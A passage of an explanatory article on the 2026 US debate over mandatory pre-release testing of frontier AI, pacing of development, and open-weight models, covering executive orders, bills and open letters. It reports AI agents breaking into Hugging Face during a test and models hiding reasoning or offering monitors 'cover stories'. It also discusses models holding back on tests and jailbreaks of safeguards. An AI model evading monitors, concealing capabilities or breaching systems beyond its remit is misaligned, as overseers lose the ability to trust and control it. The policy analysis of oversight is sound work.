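# Mandatory AI testing, open-weight models and the charge of regulatory capture

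## How testing, pacing and open-weight models became one dispute

The dispute over mandatory AI testing is about who may release a powerful AI model and on what terms. It ran through 2026, mostly in the United States. Several AI companies, legislators and safety advocates want the law to require tests of the most capable models before release, and some also want governments to help set how fast those models improve. Defenders of freely downloadable models answer that such rules would shut out competitors of the largest laboratories. Many of them call the proposals regulatory capture, which means that regulation is steered, by design or over time, towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's.

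A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Anyone can download an open-weight model's file, run it and modify it, though the training data and code may stay private. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or of licensed hosts. Customers send it requests over the internet, and the developer can monitor their use and cut off their access. Some companies offer both kinds, including OpenAI, which sells closed models and has also published an open-weight one.

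Both sides agree that developers give up control of a model when they publish its weights, but they disagree about whether this is good. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the developer can then no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. For supporters of open weights, the main attraction is that no single company controls who uses the model or how.

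A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. There is no agreed cutoff, so each law or proposal sets its own coverage threshold, based on training compute, revenue or measured capability. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocates are not calling for a halt. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that in Amodei's version, training continues, but companies spend longer aligning and safeguarding their models, and outsiders confirm that they have done so.

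### How a pre-deployment test runs

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before its developer releases it or uses it internally. Typically the developer gives a few outside teams access to a finished or nearly finished model in the weeks before launch. In the United States, the government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). METR, a non-profit research group, gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testers give the model tasks that would help an attacker, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and record how far it gets. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine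 (2026). Other tests check alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developer and users intend or pursues a task by means nobody authorised.

Closed models usually ship with safeguards that block dangerous requests, so testers also try to break those safeguards. Practitioners call this red-teaming, and they call a method that gets past the safeguards a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, and that none of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities at once. Anthropic added that someone would probably find one in time, and that narrower jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the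 industry.

When testing is voluntary, a bad result has no legal effect. The developer may strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model to selected customers, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that this left the public dependent on the discretion of a few executives, however responsible that decision looked.

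Compulsory testing can mean different things depending on who may act on the result. OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in its comments on the plan that CAISI could not block a launch, and that a developer could release a model once a deadline had passed even if the testers had not finished. How much the rule constrained developers would then depend on CAISI's staffing. Anthropic's proposal of the same month goes further. According to the technology site The Decoder, qualified third parties would test models in four areas (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three), and a government agency could block a model or pull it from the market.

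If a danger comes to light months after launch, an agency can pull a closed model by ordering its developer to switch it off. Such an order achieves little for an open-weight model once thousands of people hold copies. The test before release is the last point at which anyone can stop an open-weight model, so a developer who fails it cannot release now and repair later. A rule that applies to every powerful model, even if it never mentions open weights, may therefore burden the people who publish them most.

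### From a report of vetting to a voluntary order

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed and reorganised it. It cannot compel anyone and works through voluntary agreements. Hatheway noted that it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Industry sources told *The New York Times* that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI.

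On 4 May the *Times* reported that the White House was weighing an executive order to create a working group of officials and executives, which would develop ways for the government to see new models before release. Under one option, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other security offices would run the review, though it would not necessarily stop a model's release. The next day CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

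The administration had spent its first year dismantling such rules. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the reversal above all to Mythos Preview and the alarm it caused in Washington. Officials appear to have been acting before they had any formal process. In *AI #167*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported on 7 May that the White House had stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, and that the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett had compared the coming regime to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Thezvi considered drug approval about the worst template available, unless the aim was to stall American AI.

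President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing.

Its third section, on frontier models, places duties only on agencies. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers who join the framework can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The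 partners get the model early, so the government's access may come well before public release. Under the section's final clause, nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm that compared the draft with the signed order.

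The order does much less than an American version of drug approval would. It covers only cyber capability, not biological weapons, chemical weapons or alignment. It also doesn't name CAISI. The agencies consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, a role that BGR Group says was missing from the May draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers thought the agencies might still build on CAISI's evaluations, given how much of the government's technical expertise is there. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check which models fall above it or whether the NSA treats companies alike.

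The text does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. Its design gives trusted partners early access before a wider release, which suits a company that admits customers account by account. An open-weight developer could follow the same steps until it published the weights, but after that it could no longer expand access in stages.

By 12 August the framework was going ahead. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others had met officials to discuss it. It also reported that the testing standards were still classified and that the White House had announced no agreement with any company.

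### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, alongside Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

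The two parties gave different accounts of the cause. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak to it, verbally. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. A senior official, unnamed in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

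The way the affair ended fits the first account a little better. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the remedy was a single filter against one technique that researchers at Amazon had flagged, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. So the vulnerability was probably narrow, but neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge how dangerous it was or whether Anthropic had been slow to fix it. The government first let a select group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers had Fable 5 again on 1 July.

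Both Anthropic and OpenAI came under pressure. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI, too, had received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Fable 5 had gone through the kind of pre-deployment testing that advocates want to make compulsory, with the government among the testers, yet the government ordered its withdrawal within days. The new framework was voluntary, but the government could still force a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic concluded that the government should have the power to block models, but that this power should rest on a statute, with a transparent process and technical evidence. The directive took effect within hours because one company controlled access to the model. People who publish open weights could conclude that an administration willing to act that fast against a closed model might prefer to stop an open-weight one before its release.

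### Kimi K3 and the summer of letters

In July attention turned to China, where Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) listed the model among the signs that AI was speeding up AI research, because it had designed a chip to run a small model built on Kimi K3's own architecture. American officials began to talk of curbs on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones and that the government would look into them in the coming weeks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office regarded Chinese distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as a form of intellectual-property theft.

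Axios pointed out at the time that Bessent's position had a problem, because the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models and nobody could say what "the same standards" would require. Advocates of open models also feared that a campaign against distillation would in practice restrict open weights, including models whose developers had copied nobody. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who warned of regulatory capture, since the two companies most vocal about the risks of powerful open-weight models, Anthropic and OpenAI, compete with those models.

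Three public statements, all collected by Willison, followed within five days. On 24 July, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, published a letter defending open weights, which OpenAI later signed. On 27 July Anthropic, which had not signed, replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but did want action against industrial-scale distillation. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison gives 1,324 signatories for the pacing letter. A copy of the list from its first day, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134, of whom 267 signed anonymously.

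Amodei himself had signed, and he developed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The September essay called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities, partly because AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face that summer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement.

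### Three questions that public argument runs together

By December, a phrase such as "AI regulation" could mean a ban on open weights, mandatory testing or a limit on the pace of AI development. People who reject one of these often write as though they had refuted the others.

Few parties to this dispute ask for a ban on open weights. Anthropic denies ever having wanted one. OpenAI told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were not an argument against openness, and it signed the July letter. The current proposals are narrower, such as holding Chinese models to American standards, which was discussed in July. Defenders of open weights mostly fear a ban as a side effect of a distillation rule or a test that no published model could pass.

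Whether all very capable models should be tested is a separate question, because a testing requirement could apply however a developer distributes the model. Someone can support testing every such model and also support letting anyone download any model that passes. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as passing. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testers have to assess what it could do without them, but they can give a closed model some credit for safeguards that stay in place.

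Pacing has less to do with the release of models than testing or open weights do. It concerns training and the use of AI inside laboratories to build its successors, most of which happens before any customer sees a model. A complete ban on open weights would not by itself slow a closed laboratory, and a testing rule would slow one only for as long as the tests took. Some legislators think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, while Amodei thinks even a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

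OpenAI's record shows that a company can support mandatory testing and pacing while defending open weights. It signed the letter in defence of open weights and proposed mandatory testing by CAISI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier. The June executive order includes a voluntary test for cyber risk but no limit on pace and no rule on open weights. The suspicion of capture also depends on the policy. A ban on open weights would remove some of the closed laboratories' competitors outright, and a testing duty would take up those competitors' time and money, but a speed limit would, at least on paper, bind the leading laboratories first.

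## The case for mandatory testing and a governed pace

The case for compelling AI companies to test their models, and for limiting how fast they advance, rests on four claims:

1. Some harms that a very capable AI model could cause would be severe, and nobody could reverse them.
2. Companies that compete with each other do less to prevent those harms than the public would want.
3. Voluntary promises do not solve the problem, because a single company that breaks its promise can cause the harm.
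4. The law should therefore apply the same tests to every sufficiently capable model, open-weight or closed.

Few proponents rely equally on all four. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, starts from the harm. In a September interview with Reuters, published in The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*, he dismissed talk of human extinction as "over the top" but worried about swarms of AI agents taking over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. He wanted Congress to set safety protocols by the end of the year, possibly on the British model. He thought a bipartisan Senate bill focused too much on reporting incidents after they had happened.

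In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei gives the example of a pandemic virus. A sufficiently capable model might help someone make one quickly from widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. Even if such an attack is unlikely, the possibility is a reason to test models before release, because nobody can recall a virus or published weights.

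The claim about competition comes largely from people inside the companies. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", although he thinks a company can also push its rivals to improve, because recruits and customers reward good practice. A company that delays a launch to improve its safeguards bears the cost itself, whereas an accident would mostly hurt other people. Legal liability only partly corrects this, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets. But Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without being legally required to, so competition evidently leaves room for restraint. It still makes restraint expensive, and the public has no assurance that executives will keep choosing it.

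The strongest argument for compulsory testing is that a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Amodei gives this as the reason self-regulation is not enough, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. His reasoning fits catastrophes better than ordinary product safety. Roads are much safer when nine out of ten carmakers fit good brakes, but one laboratory in ten can still release a model that can design a pathogen, even if the other nine guard against such a model.

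But an American statute would bind only companies within its reach, and one careless foreign developer could do the same damage. Amodei's answer is tighter export controls on chips. He thinks they would preserve the American lead over China and so give companies room to work more carefully, the Greek technology site Infocom reports. He has asked Congress to attach three such bills (the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act) to the annual defence bill. A lead helps against a rival government that is trying to reach powerful AI first, but it helps much less against a foreign developer who is six months behind and still publishes a dangerous model.

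Treating open-weight and closed models equally also assumes that danger depends mainly on what a model can do and that testers can measure it. Measuring it is harder when users may alter the model after testing.

### Anthropic's statement of 27 July

By late July, Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed the letter in defence of open weights. Google and OpenAI had initially abstained but signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's absence added to the suspicion of regulatory capture.

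Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He also thought a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would be misdirected, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal.

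He instead asked for the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also called for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

The exemption for less capable models comes from recent industry proposals, which Amodei welcomed. They would test the most capable models regardless of country of origin or form of release, and entirely exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and academia. Anthropic's own June framework drew the line partly by company size. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI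 research. A well-funded newcomer below both money limits could then publish a very capable model untested. That spares startups, but it fits badly with the argument that one careless developer is enough. Anthropic proposes to review the criteria every year and eventually move to thresholds based on capability, which would narrow the gap.

Amodei said that open-weight models may carry a higher risk, but he wanted them tested to find out whether they do. He also pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make them safer. He agreed with the July letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He disputed its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

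Amodei also admitted in the statement that testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". He thought limited cooperation was possible because preventing biological weapons made with AI is in China's interest too. Global testing would be hard to achieve, and it matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. An American rule can reach any closed model that American customers use, but an attacker can download a foreign open-weight model that no American agency has tested. Amodei's argument against banning Chinese models therefore also applies to a purely American testing rule.

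### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, but the other two steps needed governments. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and that eleven weeks after the essay there was still no new law.

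On 30 November Amodei set out what a law should contain. He would apply it only to companies at the frontier.

Those companies would have to assess the alignment of each new frontier model, along with their own monitoring and security, whenever they began to train the model or use it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. In July Amodei had asked for tests before release. The earlier trigger matters because a duty that begins at release would have come too late for the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, an incident Mills (2026) recalls in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

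Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test AI models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. An agency could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece that attacks the plan, describes it similarly. It adds that the agency would have to follow a defined administrative process, and that testers would also check how well a company protects its weights and algorithmic secrets.

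Every frontier company would also have to host embedded evaluators, who could be government officials or staff of licensed private organisations. Amodei bases this idea on bank supervision, where government examiners work inside the largest banks.

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. Amodei accepts AI that assists human developers, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and work on safety would probably be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that slows a nuclear reaction. Humans would use the time to test the model and improve its safeguards.

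With a 60-day wait, a company could hand development from one model to the next at most about six times a year, and with a 90-day wait about four times. The rule would not limit how much more capable each model was than the last. Anthropic is trying out its own 14-day version.

The last principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, ties capability to safeguards, an approach he prefers to capping computing power. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each. If a company lacked the measures required for a model, the agency could block its training or deployment, even if nobody had shown an imminent danger. This would move the burden of proof from the agency to the company. According to Diario TI, however, the essay gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say how often the agency would block a model.

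Amodei wants two further conditions that would limit what companies could gain from such a law. The federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with the rules.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. Diario TI notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them at will. Amodei also says that no one should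 trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

### How the other proposals differ

OpenAI's position also hardened over the year. Its June plan gave CAISI no power to stop a launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also criticises the plan for leaving "severe risk" undefined, although the plan's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. Common Dreams judged Amodei's plan more detailed and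 more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI and the other large companies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would require companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the most powerful models to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it. It would also place a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build AI.

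Two representatives and four co-sponsors introduced the Frontier Act in July. Under the definitions in Representative Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act*, licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring are adequate, rather than just check that the company follows its own plan. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development.

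Senator Mark Warner's approach is closer to a test of the model itself. A draft bill he posted in July (Warner, 2026) has a section on testing frontier models before public release and would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

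In their July letter, covered in ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the employees asked for the means to slow development rather than for a test.

| Proposal | What is tested | By whom | Who can block | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles, November | Frontier models and their developers' safeguards, from training onwards | Government agencies or licensed third parties | An agency, for unacceptable risk or missing safeguards | Same tests for open and closed, under his July statement |
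| OpenAI's plan, June | The most powerful models, before release | CAISI | Nobody; a deadline lets the developer proceed | Not established; OpenAI signed the letter defending them |
| Senator Mark Warner's draft, July | Frontier models, before public release | Not established; the draft creates an AI Risk Board | Not established | Not established |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | A large developer's compliance with its own safety plan | Licensed auditors | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; blocking power not established | Coverage depends on the developer's revenue and models |
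| Frontier Act, July | The adequacy of a very large developer's safety practices | Licensed independent assessors | The commerce secretary, for "imminent catastrophic risk" | Duties depend on the developer's revenue and resources |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing; it asks for tools to pace development | Not applicable | Nobody yet | Concerns development, not release |

The proposals differ most in when a government may step in. Amodei's agency could act if safeguards were missing. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary would have to wait for an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the act's definition of catastrophe starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the act, concludes that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the act's four triggers for a "critical safety incident",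 including a model's escape from its developer's control, require no harm. Officials could therefore learn of an escape and still lack the power to stop the next training run.

Requiring the danger to be imminent protects companies from arbitrary orders such as the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversible harm, because the weights may already be public by the time the danger is imminent. After Amodei's essay, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, an industry draft from October, had a similarly narrow blocking power.

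In September the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill and discussing a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters report, adds that federal courts might be involved when the government wanted to block a release, and that companies could challenge the decision there. President Trump said existing powers were adequate. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

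### Supporters who sell no AI

The demand for mandatory testing did not start with the large laboratories. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit models to the Department of Energy before deploying them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the company, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Both senators presented the bill as a check on technology companies that had rushed unsafe products to market. Anthropic was mostly asking for transparency rules at the time, and began calling for mandatory testing in June 2026, after its experience with Mythos Preview.

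On 16 September a coalition of organisations wrote to Senate leaders with demands that go further in one respect than the laboratories' own. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause alongside AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. They want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and they want mandatory independent audits. They argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They would not be satisfied with an audit of a company's compliance with its own safety plan, which the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan offered.

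The coalition relies on distrust of the companies, while Amodei relies more on the danger of a single defector. Several of its members were campaigning for product safety or honest government long before AI chatbots existed, so they did not need the AI labs to give them the argument. The letter describes the risks as "catastrophic and plausibly existential", which is stronger language than Warner would accept.

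Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that follows the coalition's preference for government standards. NIST would write the standards, government and independent experts would test continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, was more guarded. She said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept a federal bill that restricted what states could do.

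### What laboratory employees said in November

On 24 November, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her more than two dozen sources, all unnamed, were familiar with debates inside the companies. They said some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others thought researchers could fix the problem. Her report is probably the origin of a claim, which circulated in late November, that AI developers had asked their companies to stop releasing their newest models. That claim overstates her findings, because she reported no petition or joint request to management.

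Her report still has some support on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Amodei confirmed part of the account on 30 November, when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. But the claims about how the unreleased models behave come from anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check those claims.

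Some of the people Mills describes would keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. Pre-release testing would then do little, because the models that frightened the staff would never be released. Keeping those models internal would also leave the greatest capabilities with a few firms, the outcome defenders of open weights fear most. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Casar wanted the employees to speak to the public directly, and that Senator Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off legislation until the following year.

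### The objection that testing is too weak

Several researchers who share Amodei's fears think his plan would not prevent a loss of control. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He is partly right about the pace. Four handovers a year would be slow if each brought a modest gain, but not if each model were far better at AI research than the one before. An agency could lengthen the wait in that case, but it would need to notice in time and have the political support to act.

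Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, oppose any case-by-case judgment of models. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Common Dreams quotes their warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", a phrase also often used by people who think the same plan is far too strict.

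Mills's sources make this objection concrete. Researchers have long monitored models by having them write out their reasoning step by step, but the sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, a clean test result is hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or may only have behaved well while under observation. Dangerous skills may be easier to test for than intentions, since a model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can, although one that fails may have been holding back. Testing is therefore better supported as a defence against misuse than as proof that a system will remain under control.

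The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts its enforcement. He writes that the major laboratories already test their models and invite third parties to test them, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. A determined company could also game its risk assessments. He says the laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's provision for blocking models addresses some of these concerns, but an agency needs reliable measurements before it can decide what to block.

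Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe no one could build AI safely. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar conclude that slowing down is not enough. On 3 September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. WLRN listed the bill as unintroduced on 16 September, while Common Dreams says they introduced it that month. Sanders's proposal includes a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

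The ban avoids the problem of certifying a superintelligent system as safe, since no such system would be lawful, but it requires a workable definition of superintelligence. According to a summary, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as those capable of dominating humans. Existing models exceed most people at some cognitive tasks and fall short at others, so a court would need to know which tasks counted and how well a system had to perform. Someone would also have to measure that performance, preferably before training ended, and a model that could deceive its safety testers could also hide its capabilities.

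## The open-source case against restrictions on model release

In 2026, open-source advocates argued mostly against a ban on open-weight models. Mandatory testing is a milder measure, so the same arguments may not succeed against it. Some of the best-known advocates would accept testing on certain terms. Others fear that a test designed around closed models would amount to a ban on open ones, even if the rules promised equal treatment.

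### The letter of 24 July

The July letter in defence of open weights is the closest thing the movement has to a common statement. Its final version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the programmers who started sharing their code in the 1980s, whose successors' work now supports most of the internet. The signatories want America's lead in AI judged by how widely the technology spreads through the economy rather than by a single frontier model.

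They call the risks of open weights "real and distinct", and concede that the original developer can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition, because people defending computer systems need models about as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also want more computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. On distillation, they want the law to target unlawful copying of closed models without restricting a technique that developers use routinely.

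The letter is much vaguer about testing. The signatories write that openness makes careful evaluation and red teaming possible, along with "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They do not say who should run the evaluations, whether the law should require them, or whether a bad result should stop a release. The phrase "demonstrated harms" is also ambiguous. If it includes harms that testers have produced in a laboratory, it fits pre-deployment testing well. If someone must already have suffered the harm, no agency could block a model before its release.

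This vagueness probably helped the list of signatories grow. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Nearly 200 startups had made the same plea to the White House the day before, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, although Altman said he was "glad to see" the support. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* gives an early count of 77, Willison later recorded 235, and Microsoft has since closed the list at more than 270.

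The letter's wording never changed, so OpenAI signed the same text that Nvidia and Meta had launched. A month earlier it had proposed that CAISI test the most powerful models before release, and it evidently saw no contradiction. Anthropic remained the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Yet OpenAI's position on compulsory testing is closer to Anthropic's than to that of many other signatories, so signing the letter is a poor guide to whether a company would accept a testing law. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open weights, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

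### Access and competition

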